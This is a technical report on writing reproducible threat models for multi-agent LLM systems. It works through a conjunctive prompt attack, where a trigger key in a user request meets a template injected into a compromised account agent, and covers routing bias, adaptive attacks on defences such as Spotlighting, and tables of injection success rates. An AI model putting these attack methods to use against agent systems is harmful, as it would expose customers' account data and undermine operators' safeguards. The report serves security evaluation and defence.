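# Reproducible threat models for LLM agent systems: attacker capabilities, routing distributions and activation conditions

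## What a threat model for LLM agents has to specify

A threat model describes what an attacker wants from a system, knows about it and can do to it. Security engineers write one before they test a system, because a test result means little without it. The systems in this report consist of several agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that keeps track of a task over several turns, plans its steps and carries them out by calling external tools or messaging other agents. Developers increasingly connect such agents so that one passes work to another. An attack on such a system can succeed or fail depending on which agent receives which piece of work, so a description of the attacker alone is not enough to determine how dangerous the attack is.

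### One request through several agents

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an assistant to find flights from New York to Los Angeles next week, check an account's rewards balance and suggest nearby hotels. A client agent, also called the orchestrator, splits the request into three segments, one per subtask. A router then picks a remote agent for each segment, normally a flight agent, an account agent and a hotel agent. Each remote agent combines its segment with its prompt, a set of standing instructions, and passes both to a large language model (LLM), which may call a tool such as a flight search or a customer database. The client agent then combines the three answers into a reply. The account agent is the sensitive remote agent because its tools can access personal data.

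The client agent cannot inspect the remote agents, whose prompts and models may belong to other companies and run on those companies' machines. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common language for exchanges between agents, makes this a design principle. Under Google's specification, agents work together based on declared capabilities and need not share their internal plans or how they implement their tools. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a planning agent that delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has never interacted with, and points out that A2A does not describe what the vendor's agent calls inside its own process. If somebody altered the vendor's prompt, the client's side would have no direct way of seeing the change.

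A language model receives its operator's instructions and everybody else's text as one sequence, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts it should obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will treat it as an instruction. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls a prompting attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user. The attack is a direct prompt injection if that user adds instructions to the more trusted ones from the application's designer, and a jailbreak if the aim is to get around restrictions on the model's output. A traveller whose request tells the model to show somebody else's account would be attempting direct injection.

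In indirect prompt injection, the attacker can attack the system without sending it a message. For example, the owner of a hotel website might hide an instruction in a page, which the hotel agent then retrieves along with the room prices. According to Chu, this weakness arises because most implementations treat text returned from the environment as authoritative, even though it is the least trustworthy input an agent has.

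Someone at a supplier could also tamper with the account agent's prompt before the traveller types anything. Chu lists six classes of actor who might be hostile (developers, operators, users, peer agents, suppliers and whoever controls the environment) and notes that a malicious operator and a malicious supplier call for different controls. So nobody can say whether the travel assistant is secure until the threat model specifies the attacker.

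### Goal, knowledge and capability

Machine-learning researchers took their approach to specifying threat models from computer security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces this approach to work by Barreno and colleagues in 2010, before deep learning. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) described a field scattered across several research communities with hardly any shared vocabulary, and offered a unifying threat model based on the attack surface and the attacker's goals and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the rules in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. They wrote it at a time when other researchers soon broke most published defences. They define a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities,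 and regard it as part of the defence.

Their argument rests on falsifiability, the requirement that some experiment could refute a scientific claim. If a vendor claims that the travel assistant resists attack but nobody has stated which attacks, nobody learns anything from a test. The vendor can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope, and a critic can refute the claim simply by imagining an attacker who rewrites the model's weights.

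The goal determines which failures matter. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malicious. For the travel assistant, a leaked account history might count as a success for the attacker, while a poor hotel suggestion might not. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker can observe and capability as what the attacker can alter. Being able to add a paragraph to the account agent's prompt is therefore a capability, and an attacker might have it without the knowledge that comes from reading the rest of the prompt.

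Research on image classifiers shows why a precise threat model is useful. The attacker may usually replace an image x with any image x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between two images; under one common choice of d, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Researchers who use the same d and ε are working on the same problem. They can define robustness as a quantity that is in principle computable, such as the model's average loss when the attacker picks the worst permitted x′ for every image. Carlini and colleagues concede that this attacker is a poor match for real ones, but they keep the model because a classifier that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. A classifier that withstands the small changes may still fail against a freer attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and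 More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls for measurable objectives for language models as well, but agent systems have no obvious equivalent of ε.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that dates to 1883, is that a defence must not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, but Carlini and colleagues require that it be easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A single random vector added to every output does not meet them, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the output with the expected one. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven defences,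 any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries.

The distinction between a draw and its distribution applies rather well to routing. The attacker may not see the draw that sends a particular segment to an agent, but anyone who claims that a defence works should assume that the attacker knows the probabilities behind it. Someone who claims that an attack works can assume an attacker who knows less, which makes the claim more worrying. Arif and colleagues do this by treating the deployed models and the routing logic as black boxes.

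### Why a description in prose fixes no number

The standard headings for a threat model are still the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by these three and by the stage of learning at which the attack occurs. But a threat model can specify all three and still be consistent with a wide range of success rates.

In a hypothetical example, two teams measure how often an attack succeeds under a threat model that specifies only that the attacker controls one remote agent and wants it to misbehave. Each team builds a travel assistant with twenty remote agents, and the attacker controls the account agent. When this agent receives the account segment, it gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and makes an unauthorised call to the customer database 30% of the time. The first team's router picks one of the twenty agents at random, and the team counts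 every wrong answer as a success, so it reports 1/20 × 0.8, or 4%. The second team's router always sends account segments to the account agent, and the team counts only unauthorised calls, so it reports 30%. If the teams had swapped success tests but kept their routers, they would have reported 1.5% and 80%. All four results are consistent with the threat model, because it specifies neither how the router assigns segments nor which misbehaviour counts as success.

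Most published threat models for agents leave the same gap. Chu characterises an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, and with some reason calls this richer than what most earlier surveys use. The scheme is good for locating an attack and deciding where a control belongs, but it omits the probability that a router delivers a segment to the hostile agent, so it would assign both teams the same adversary. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) organises more than thirty attack techniques into four domains and lists attack success rates from eight studies side by side. An attack success rate (ASR) is the measured share of episodes or goals that count as successful attacks. The rates run from at least 50% for an adaptive form of indirect prompt injection to 100% for a backdoor planted in a model, with jailbreaks and poisoned retrieval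 databases in between. The list is fair evidence that many kinds of attack work in some systems, but not that backdoors are twice as effective as injection, because the eight studies attack different things in different systems.

This error can occur even in a single study of a single model with no router. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, in which one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. For the higher score, the original experimenters drew 392 responses to each prompt (eight from each of 49 sampling settings), used a scoring model to select the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if that response passed. For the lower score, they drew one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each independent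 try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the two scores estimate different things even though they share a name.

### The threat model as a triple

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that experimenters define a quantity before measuring it. Their probabilistic threat model is a triple M = (s, D, C), where s is a success criterion, D is a distribution over attack goals, and C is a set of conditions on the attacker.

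The success criterion s is a function that takes a response R and the prompt P that led to it, and returns 1 if the response amounts to the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it does not. For the travel assistant, s might return 1 whenever the account agent reveals account data to anyone but the account's holder. Chouldechova and colleagues call s an oracle because experimenters can seldom consult it directly. Experimenters rely instead on a judge, which may be a person, a simple text match or another language model, and the judge's errors distort the measured rate. A criterion can also be precise but have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

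The goal distribution sets how much each of the attacker's goals counts toward the result. In jailbreaking, it is a distribution over harmful prompts before the attacker disguises them. For the travel assistant, it might give a weight of 0.5 to reading a rewards balance, 0.3 to transferring the points and 0.2 to changing the contact address. An attack that reads balances 90% of the time but never achieves the other two goals would then have a success probability of 0.45. A team that tested only balance reading would report 0.9 for the same attack.

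The travel example does not quite fit the original definition. A jailbreaking prompt contains the attacker's goal, whereas the traveller's request is innocent and the harm comes from what the account agent does with one third of it. Arif and colleagues therefore average over a distribution of user queries. An agent threat model needs distributions over both attacker goals and user queries, or one joint distribution, because a request with no account segment may give the attacker nothing to exploit, however the goals are weighted.

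The conditions include the constraints on the attacker, the attacker's resources and information, and anything else that governs the attempt. In the case that Arif and colleagues study, the attacker has altered the prompt of exactly one remote agent and can write the user's request, but may not modify the model weights, the client agent or the routing mechanism. A threat model needs to separate the quantities the attacker may choose from those the attacker has to accept more carefully than a list of conditions does.

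Chouldechova and colleagues add an aggregation rule to the triple, which turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. For example, the rule might count an attack as successful if at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, or it might allow only one attempt. The triple and the rule together define one number to estimate, the attack success probability. A measured ASR is an estimate of this probability and may be a good or bad one.

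### Routing and activation

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote their definition for jailbreaking, and they expect the ideas to hold for other kinds of adversarial testing by prompt. In their set-up, a prompt P goes directly into a target system, which returns a response, so delivery is not in question. In the travel assistant, a threat model must first specify whether the prompt arrives, since the client agent splits the request and the router may send the decisive segment to an agent that the attacker does not control. Arrival may not be enough if the attack also needs something already in place at the receiving agent.

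So a threat model for agents requires two more entries. The routing distribution gives, for each segment, the probability that the router sends it to each remote agent. The activation condition is a logical statement of everything that must be true together for the attack to take effect. Both fit under C, but C is vague enough that an author could leave them out without anyone noticing. The omission matters because the routing distribution alone accounts for a factor of twenty between the two imaginary teams.

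The conjunctive prompt attack of Arif and colleagues shows why a threat model needs both entries. The attacker splits the attack into two halves, each meant to look harmless on its own. The trigger key is a string in the user's request, for instance in the segment about the rewards balance. The injected template is text in the prompt of the compromised agent, here the account agent. The harmful behaviour is supposed to occur only when the router sends the segment containing the key to the agent with the template. Nothing is supposed to happen if the key goes to the hotel agent, or if the account agent handles a segment without the key. Earlier attacks on chains of agents passed one malicious instruction along until some agent obeyed it, and a filter might have caught that instruction on the way. A filter that inspects one message at a time has much less to detect in a conjunctive attack.

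In one of their experiments, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the router. The experiment used a simulated system whose agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded in 22% of episodes when the key had no influence on routing, and in 73% when the key could raise an account segment's probability of reaching the compromised agent by as much as 0.8. When only the key or only the template was present, the rate never exceeded 5%. The description "the attacker controls one remote agent" doesn't distinguish the 22% case from the 73% case.

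## What the attacker controls and what stays fixed

The 22% and 73% results for GPT-5-mini differ only in the routing bias ρ, the amount a trigger key adds to the probability that an account-related segment is routed to the compromised agent. Arif and colleagues set ρ to 0 for the first result and 0.8 for the second. How worrying the 73% is depends on what determines ρ in a real system. If an attacker can raise it from 0 to 0.8 through word choice, the result applies to many systems that route by content, but if ρ is a property of the router, it applies only to systems whose routers respond that strongly to trigger keys.

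### Four groups of quantities

The quantities in a threat model fall into four groups, according to what determines their values. The attacker chooses some, such as the wording of a message. The system fixes others for the whole test, such as the weights of a hosted model. The defender chooses which filters to install and which tools each agent may call. The rest are random, including the router's draw for a particular segment.

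A quantity's group depends on its role in the test, so it can change from one test to another. The model behind the account agent is fixed when a team tests one product, but the defender chooses it when the team compares two models to decide which to buy. If a router picks the model at random for each request, the model belongs with the quantities determined by chance.

A threat model has to specify the set of permitted values for each quantity the attacker chooses, just as ε limits the changes to an image. It also has to specify the value of each fixed quantity and the distribution of each quantity left to chance. For the defender's choices, it has to specify the options and whether the attacker learns which one the defender took.

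Putting a quantity in the wrong group changes the result. Suppose a key works 90% of the time in the account segment and never works in the flight or hotel segment. A tester who places the key in one of the three at random will report 30%, but an attacker who can choose the segment will succeed 90% of the time. Conversely, giving the attacker a choice that no real attacker has makes the system look less safe than it is.

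### Why the order of choice matters

An attacker who chooses after the defender has an advantage. In a hypothetical example, the travel company can install one of two filters and the attacker can use one of two attacks, with these success rates:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Attack 2 | 80% | 10% |

If the attacker has to commit first, the company installs filter A against attack 1 or filter B against attack 2, and the attacker gets 10% at best. If the company has to commit first, the attacker gets 80% against filter A and 70% against filter B, so the company can't hold the rate below 70%. In general, let π(x, y) be the attack success probability when the attacker chooses x and the defender chooses y. Then

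max_x min_y π(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x π(x, y).

The left side is what the attacker gets by moving first and the right side is what it gets by moving second, so the attacker never does worse by waiting.

The company can recover some of the loss by choosing its filter at random. If it applies filter A to a random 4/9 of requests and filter B to the rest, each attack succeeds about 41% of the time. An attacker who knows these odds can do no better, as long as the company picks the filter after the attack is made. An attacker who can see the pick first again succeeds 70% or 80% of the time.

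Many published tests of defences reuse attack strings collected before the defence existed, so the attacker cannot respond to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and change their attacks accordingly. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

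Three of the 12 defences rely on prompting alone. One targets jailbreaks, and the other two, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on tool-using agents. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. A competition with over 500 human participants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

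Knowing the design of a defence is different from having access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and internal states. Black-box attackers can only send queries, and some get back the model's scores for the possible outputs while others see only the finished text. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers at every level have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing power it takes. In their view, a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

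That assumption is right for testing a vendor's claim of robustness, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to what an attacker with a small budget could achieve. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of indirect prompt injection, allowed an attacking model at most 12 rounds to improve its text. On three benchmarks, these attacks succeeded 20% to 38% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 44% to 50% against an agent with no defence. The models, tasks and success tests all differ from those of Nasr and colleagues, so the budget alone may not explain the gap between the two papers' success rates. But both teams describe their attackers as adaptive, so that label isn't enough to predict a success rate, and a threat model also has to specify the number of attempts.

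The model that writes the attacks also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues varied it on one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 29% because it refused to write injections, while three other models reached at least 50%.

### Sorting the conjunctive attack

The threat model of Arif and colleagues sorts as follows if one takes their description at face value:

| Set by | Quantities |
|---|---|
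| Attacker | the segment that carries the trigger key; the slot for the injected template; the routing bias ρ |
| System | the account affinity α; the model weights; the client agent and how it splits requests; the routing mechanism; the topology |
| Defender | guard models; limits on tools; how much text each agent receives |
| Chance | the user's query; the router's draw for each segment; the roles of the agents in an episode |

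The account affinity α is the fixed probability that, without any key, an account-related segment goes to the compromised agent. The template's slot determines whether the injected text comes before, between or after the other parts of the agent's prompt.

The table omits which agent is compromised. In the experiments, each episode draws its agents from a pool of 20 role descriptions and marks one as compromised. A real attacker would aim for an agent with access to valuable data but might have to settle for the supplier with the weakest security. Either assumption is defensible, but they lead to different values of α because a router will rarely send account segments to, for example, a weather agent.

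In the defender's row, it matters whether the attacker or the defender chooses first. Arif and colleagues tested two controls on GPT-5-mini with ρ at 0.8. Restricting each agent to an approved list of tools reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed reduced it to 58%. They report no attempt to adapt the attack to either control, so the attacker in effect chose first. An attacker who knew about the controls might succeed more than 58% of the time.

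### Does the attacker choose the routing bias?

Arif and colleagues describe ρ in ways that are hard to reconcile. In their threat model, they forbid the attacker to modify the routing mechanism, yet they define ρ as a parameter the attacker controls and include it in the configuration the attacker optimises. In their appendix, they present ρ as an emergent effect that arises because routers built on keywords, classifiers or text similarity respond to the content of a prompt, which an attacker can exploit. In their statement of limitations, they rule out direct attacker control over routing.

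The appendix offers the most plausible reading, in which the attacker chooses words that influence the router and ρ measures how much. An experiment based on that reading would vary the words and record where the router sent them. Arif and colleagues instead set ρ directly in a simulated router, at 0, 0.4 or 0.8, or let an optimisation procedure learn a value, which they kept for the evaluation. Changing ρ in these experiments changes how the simulated router treats the same key.

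Whether the attacker can choose ρ matters because the probability of a successful attack never falls as ρ rises. Arif and colleagues estimate this probability as P_route × P_template, where P_route is the probability that the key-bearing segment reaches the compromised agent and P_template is the probability of activation once it has. They estimate P_route to be proportional to ρ. An attacker who could choose ρ freely would therefore set it to 1. Their router would then send every account segment containing the key to the compromised agent, and routing would no longer limit the attack. Letting the attacker choose ρ thus amounts to assuming the weakest router that the model allows.

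They do discourage high values by adding a penalty to the function that the optimisation minimises. For any given placement of the key and template, however, the penalty and the estimated success are both proportional to ρ, so the function has the form

constant + (λ − c)ρ,

where λ is the weight of the penalty and c is the success gained per unit of ρ. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends. The best ρ is 1 if λ is smaller than c and 0 if λ is larger, and any learned value in between reflects where the procedure started and stopped. The experimenter sets λ, and no measurement of a router enters the calculation.

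The results remain useful as a sensitivity analysis. At an intermediate ρ of 0.4, the attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 51% of episodes. For Llama-4-Scout, a larger open model, the success rate rose from 19% at ρ = 0 to 47% at ρ = 0.4 and 69% at ρ = 0.8. Operators can use these figures to estimate their exposure if a router turns out to be that sensitive. Arif and colleagues are similarly cautious, describing their findings as evidence of a class of vulnerability, not a claim about any particular router.

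Their comparison of attacks before and after optimisation is harder to interpret. On three smaller open models, the success rate averaged over the three topologies rose from 23–33% to 60–65%. The optimised attack includes a learned ρ as well as better placement of the key and template, so some of the improvement may come from a router that is easier to attack rather than from the attacker's actions. Holding ρ at the same value before and after optimisation would separate the router's effect from the attacker's.

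### Measuring the bias that a key produces

The repair is to let the attacker choose only the key, from a stated set K of permitted keys, and to treat ρ as something to measure. For a given router and a key k in K,

ρ(k) = Pr[compromised agent | account segment with k] − Pr[compromised agent | same segment without k],

averaged over a sample of account segments. The router moves to the group of fixed quantities, where the rest of the threat model already puts it. The measurement is fairly cheap when the router is a separate component, because it doesn't require the remote agents to run.

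The set K limits which keys the attacker can use, just as ε limits how much an attacker can change an image. For example, K might contain every string of up to ten words that a named filter accepts. If K included explicit instructions to the router, the attack would be an ordinary direct injection and the key would no longer look harmless.

Some evidence suggests that ρ(k) can be well above zero for hostile text. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to make the orchestrator of a six-agent system send tasks to inappropriate agents, and succeeded in 32% of attempts on the most vulnerable of three language models. But they used injected instructions, and a harmless-looking key may have a much weaker effect.

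Measuring ρ(k), rather than leaving ρ as a free parameter, also prevents the mistake of treating routing and activation as separate choices. In a hypothetical example with α at 0.3, one key raises the routing probability to 0.35 and activates the template in 90% of arrivals, so the attack succeeds 31.5% of the time. Another key raises the routing probability to 0.5 but activates the template in only 40% of arrivals, so the attack succeeds 20% of the time. The first key is better for the attacker despite its smaller ρ. Some keys might make the segment less likely to reach the compromised agent, a possibility that Arif and colleagues exclude by restricting ρ to values between 0 and 1.

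A tester who tries many keys should use one set of runs to choose the best key and another to measure it. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so reporting it would exaggerate the attacker's power.

### Who the victim is

The same adversary writes the user's request and controls a supplier's agent, so the traveller is the attacker and can't also be the victim. The likely victims are other customers whose records the account agent can reach, or the company that runs the assistant.

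For example, a dishonest employee at the account agent's supplier could add the injected template, while an accomplice uses the travel assistant as an ordinary customer and types the key. Splitting the attack helps hide it, because the agent will behave normally in the company's tests unless a tester happens to type the key. Somebody who can edit the agent's prompt may have simpler ways to steal the data, so the attack is useful only if the employee can edit the prompt but can't reach the database, for example because the supplier writes the prompts while the tools run under the travel company's credentials.

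In another arrangement, the attacker gets the key into an innocent traveller's request, perhaps through a browser extension that alters what people type or a ready-made prompt they copy from a website. The traveller may well be the victim in this case. But the attacker controls only a few words of the request, because the traveller writes the rest, and may be unable to choose which segment those words end up in, because the client agent splits the request.

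The paper's definition of success averages over a distribution of user queries, so it fits the planted key, where other people write the queries, better than it fits the accomplice. An attacker with full control of the request would submit whichever query worked best. A threat model for the planted key should therefore treat the query as random, and probably the key's position too. One for the accomplice should let the attacker choose both.

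### What the attacker steers and observes

Capability also depends on what an attacker can see. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, a study of routers that choose which language model answers a request, define four adversaries, none of whom can see a model's weights or internal activations:

- The routing-steering adversary forces a share of requests onto the cheaper model in a system that normally passes difficult requests to a stronger one. This adversary sees the routing policy but not the text of the attack.
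- The post-hoc selector sees every measured outcome and then picks the injected text that the models recognised least often.
- The generic attacker picks one text for all the models, because this attacker can't see which model will answer.
- The targeted attacker knows which model will answer and picks a text for each.

Bhatti and Vaddina assume that the attacker can steer routing, but they didn't carry out such an attack. The post-hoc selector chooses with hindsight, so its results are an upper limit on those of the generic and targeted attackers. Bhatti and Vaddina warn that a result against one adversary doesn't transfer to another.

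Bhatti and Vaddina compared the generic and targeted attackers using logged episodes in which agents built on five models encountered injected instructions. Each attacker chose from ready-made texts using half of the runs, and they scored the choice on the other half. They first measured recognition, which is how often an agent's output shows that it noticed the injection. The targeted attacker reduced GPT-5.4's recognition from 22.6% to 3.0% of episodes, and an independent check using a fixed word list found a similar drop. Recognition didn't change for the other four models, three of which never recognised an injection in either condition.

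The 19.6 points are not the increase in attack success, which rose across the five models from 70.3% with a fixed text to 80.6% with the targeted attacker. That gain shrank to 3.8 or 1.3 points under two ways of matching the runs, and its size depended on how Bhatti and Vaddina weighted them. The generic attacker gained nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the fixed text was already the most successful one available and left little room for improvement.

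Recognition matters if the defender acts on it. In an offline calculation, Bhatti and Vaddina combined the logged episodes into a system that hands the task to a fallback model whenever the original model raises no alarm. A targeted attacker who knew only the original model reduced the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, depending on the method of calculation, while one who also knew the fallback increased it by 2.6 to 11.9 points. Whether the attack raised or lowered estimated harm therefore depended on whether the attacker knew which fallback the defender had chosen. The reduction depended on one fallback, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every text except the fixed one. Without it, even the attacker who knew only the original model increased the harm.

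The conjunctive attacker combines abilities that these four adversaries hold separately. The trigger key steers routing, and the injected template depends on the attacker knowing how one particular agent will respond. Bhatti and Vaddina never vary routing control and knowledge of the model in the same experiment, so their numbers can't be multiplied to predict how well a conjunctive attack would work.

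### Which content an attacker could write

An attacker's permitted choices also depend on which text the attacker owns. Wang and colleagues divide everything an agent reads into items with a single owner each, and classify attackers by whether the task needs the item they own. A bystander owns an item that the agent meets by chance, such as an unrelated email in the same inbox, while a participant owns an item that the task needs, such as an invoice that the agent has to pay.

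Wang and colleagues allow a bystander any malicious goal because a bystander has no legitimate role in the task. They count an outcome caused by a participant as an attack only if it exceeds what that participant is entitled to claim or decide. For example, a job applicant may describe their qualifications in a CV but may not instruct the agent to hire them. A company may raise the amount on its own invoice, even if the customer is unhappy about it, but a stranger may not change the same payment through an unrelated email.

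This rule separates knowledge from write access more sharply than most threat models do. The attacker may know the agent's design, its defences and the model behind it, but may alter only text that the attacker controls. Starting with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks, the toolkit produced 183 attacks that satisfied the rule and passed its quality checks. These attacks covered 107 of the 150 tasks. They were split almost evenly between text that the task needed and text that it didn't, and neither position was consistently more dangerous. The checks rely heavily on language models, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to verify.

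The rule would exclude part of the conjunctive attack, since it bars the attacker from editing anything the user provides. It does help with the compromised agent if it is extended from text to agents. The supplier of the account agent is a participant and is entitled to report the rewards balance, so a wrong balance might just be bad data. But an instruction to the client agent to transfer the points would exceed the supplier's authority. A threat model that counts any change in the account agent's output as a success does not distinguish between these two cases.

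### Lists of attacks

Paul and Nandy describe capability by listing 14 attack vectors, or routes of attack. They tried 50 attack texts for each vector on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. They ran each vector on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all of them models from 2024, and reported the highest rate:

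| Category | Vectors and success rates |
|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | overriding instructions 22%; impersonating a privileged role 18%; hijacking the task 16% |
| Indirect injection through tools | poisoned documents 48%; external service responses 44%; altered output formats 38%; tool descriptions 42% |
| Messages between agents | poisoned responses 36%; flooding the context 28%; imitating system messages 34%; manipulating delegation 26% |
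| Cascading through the orchestrator | manipulating routing 32%; poisoning combined results 28%; preventing termination 24% |

Tools are reasonably clearly the most dangerous channel and direct injection the least. Smaller differences are unclear because a rate near 30% from 50 attempts has a standard error of about 6 points, and taking the highest rate among three models pushes every rate upwards.

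A list covers threats that the parameters of the conjunctive attack omit, such as poisoned documents and attacks that stop an agent from finishing. A tester who worked only from those parameters would not look for either. The list also gives a tester some idea of where to start.

But a rate in a list applies to one system and can't be used to calculate what happens when that system changes. If an operator replaces the orchestrator, the 32% rate for manipulating routing is only a guess for the new system. With parameters, the operator can measure ρ(k) on the new router, combine it with α and P_template, and predict the new success probability before running the whole system.

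A list of attacks can also hide differences in what the attacker needs. Paul and Nandy assume an attacker who controls content that the agents process but none of the agents themselves, yet their vector for poisoned responses begins with a compromised agent. Its 36% success rate therefore applies only after the attacker has compromised an agent. The 48% for poisoned documents includes no such earlier step, so the two rates in the list aren't comparable.

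Their results on defence also depend on the order in which attacker and defender choose. Paul and Nandy revised their attack texts to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then added four further defences and tested them with a fixed set of texts. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. The 4.2% is also hard to reproduce from their own figures. Weighting the four categories by number of vectors gives the reported 31.2% without the added defences, but 3.2% with all of them.

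*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes describing each attack by seven components. Five belong to the attack text: its innocent-looking cover, its concealment, the break from the trusted instructions, the extension of privileges and the instruction itself. The other two are the route by which the text enters the system and the route by which results return to the attacker. Testers can vary one component at a time, which a list of named attacks doesn't allow. A conjunctive attack would need two such records, one for the key and one for the template. It would also need the probability that the two meet, and the scheme has no field for that.

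## How requests reach the compromised agent

Arif and colleagues use a formula for a single routing decision to calculate how likely the key-bearing segment is to reach the compromised agent. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand, so its assumptions are easy to check.

### The routing formula

The client agent always splits a given request into the same segments. The router then makes an independent random draw for each segment.

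The odds depend on two yes-or-no properties of a segment s. The indicator I_acc(s) is 1 if the segment concerns an account, for example because it asks for a rewards balance, and 0 otherwise. The indicator I_key(s) is 1 if the segment contains the trigger key and 0 otherwise. The probability that the router picks the compromised agent is

P(compromised agent | s) = clip(α·I_acc(s) + ρ·I_acc(s)·I_key(s)),

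where α is the account affinity, ρ is the routing bias, and clip replaces any value above 1 with 1. The benign agents share the remaining probability equally.

Suppose that α is 0.3, ρ is 0.4 and there are three benign agents. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Segment | Compromised agent | Each benign agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account segment with the key | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Account segment without the key | 0.3 | 0.233 |
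| Flight segment with the key | 0 | 0.333 |
| Flight segment without the key | 0 | 0.333 |

### What follows from the formula

The best place for the key is any account segment, because the key does not affect how other segments are routed. In Arif and colleagues' model, this placement follows directly from the formula, although they use an optimisation procedure to find it. The choice of segment also does not affect their estimate of P_template, which depends only on the template's slot.

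The threat model also allows the key in only one segment, which limits the attacker. If a request had two account segments and both carried the key, at least one would reach the compromised agent with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, compared with 0.7 for a single segment.

An α of 0.3 would be odd in the travel assistant. If only the compromised agent handles accounts, 70% of ordinary questions about a rewards balance would go to agents that can't answer them, and the travel company would soon notice. A working router would have an α close to 1, so the key could add almost nothing and the attacker wouldn't need it to influence routing. A value near 0.3 makes more sense if three or four suppliers offer interchangeable account agents and the key makes the router more likely to choose the compromised one. An operator with a single account supplier should therefore probably assume that the key will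 reach the compromised agent, whatever the value of ρ.

Routing is certain once α + ρ reaches 1. A bias of 0.7 is enough when α is 0.3, and an α of 0.2 is enough when the bias is 0.8, the highest that Arif and colleagues set by hand. They write that the adversary "cannot deterministically choose which agent processes a given segment", but in their formula this is true only while α + ρ is below 1. Because the routing probability is clipped at 1, the key can raise it by at most 1 − α. A tester will therefore never see an increase of more than 0.1 from a router with an α of 0.9, however strongly the router responds to the key.

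The zeros in the table exclude stray routing, in which a flight or hotel segment reaches the account agent by mistake, but real routers make such mistakes. If 2% of hotel segments went to the compromised agent, a key in a hotel segment would occasionally reach the template, and a defender who monitored only account requests would miss those cases.

The deterministic split leaves out another way the attack can fail. A client agent that uses a language model to split requests might lose the key in paraphrasing or put it in a different segment from the question about the account. If the client kept the key and the question together 90% of the time, the probability of arrival in the example would fall from 0.7 to 0.63. The equal split among the benign agents is also unrealistic, but it does not change the result when only one agent is compromised, because only that agent's share affects the attack.

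Arif and colleagues optimise the attack using an estimate of P_route that omits α. When ρ is 0, the estimated probability of arrival is 0, while the routing formula gives 0.3. When ρ is 0.4, the estimate for a key in the account segment is at most 0.4, while the formula gives 0.7. The estimate is still higher for the account segment, but it poorly predicts how often the key arrives.

### How real routers choose

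Arif and colleagues intend the formula to represent several kinds of router. A keyword rule might send every segment containing the word "rewards" to the account agent. A similarity router converts the segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the agent whose description or past requests have the closest embedding. A classifier trained on past requests scores each agent and picks the one with the highest score or one whose score passes a threshold. In many agent frameworks, a language model reads the segment and a description of each agent and names one.

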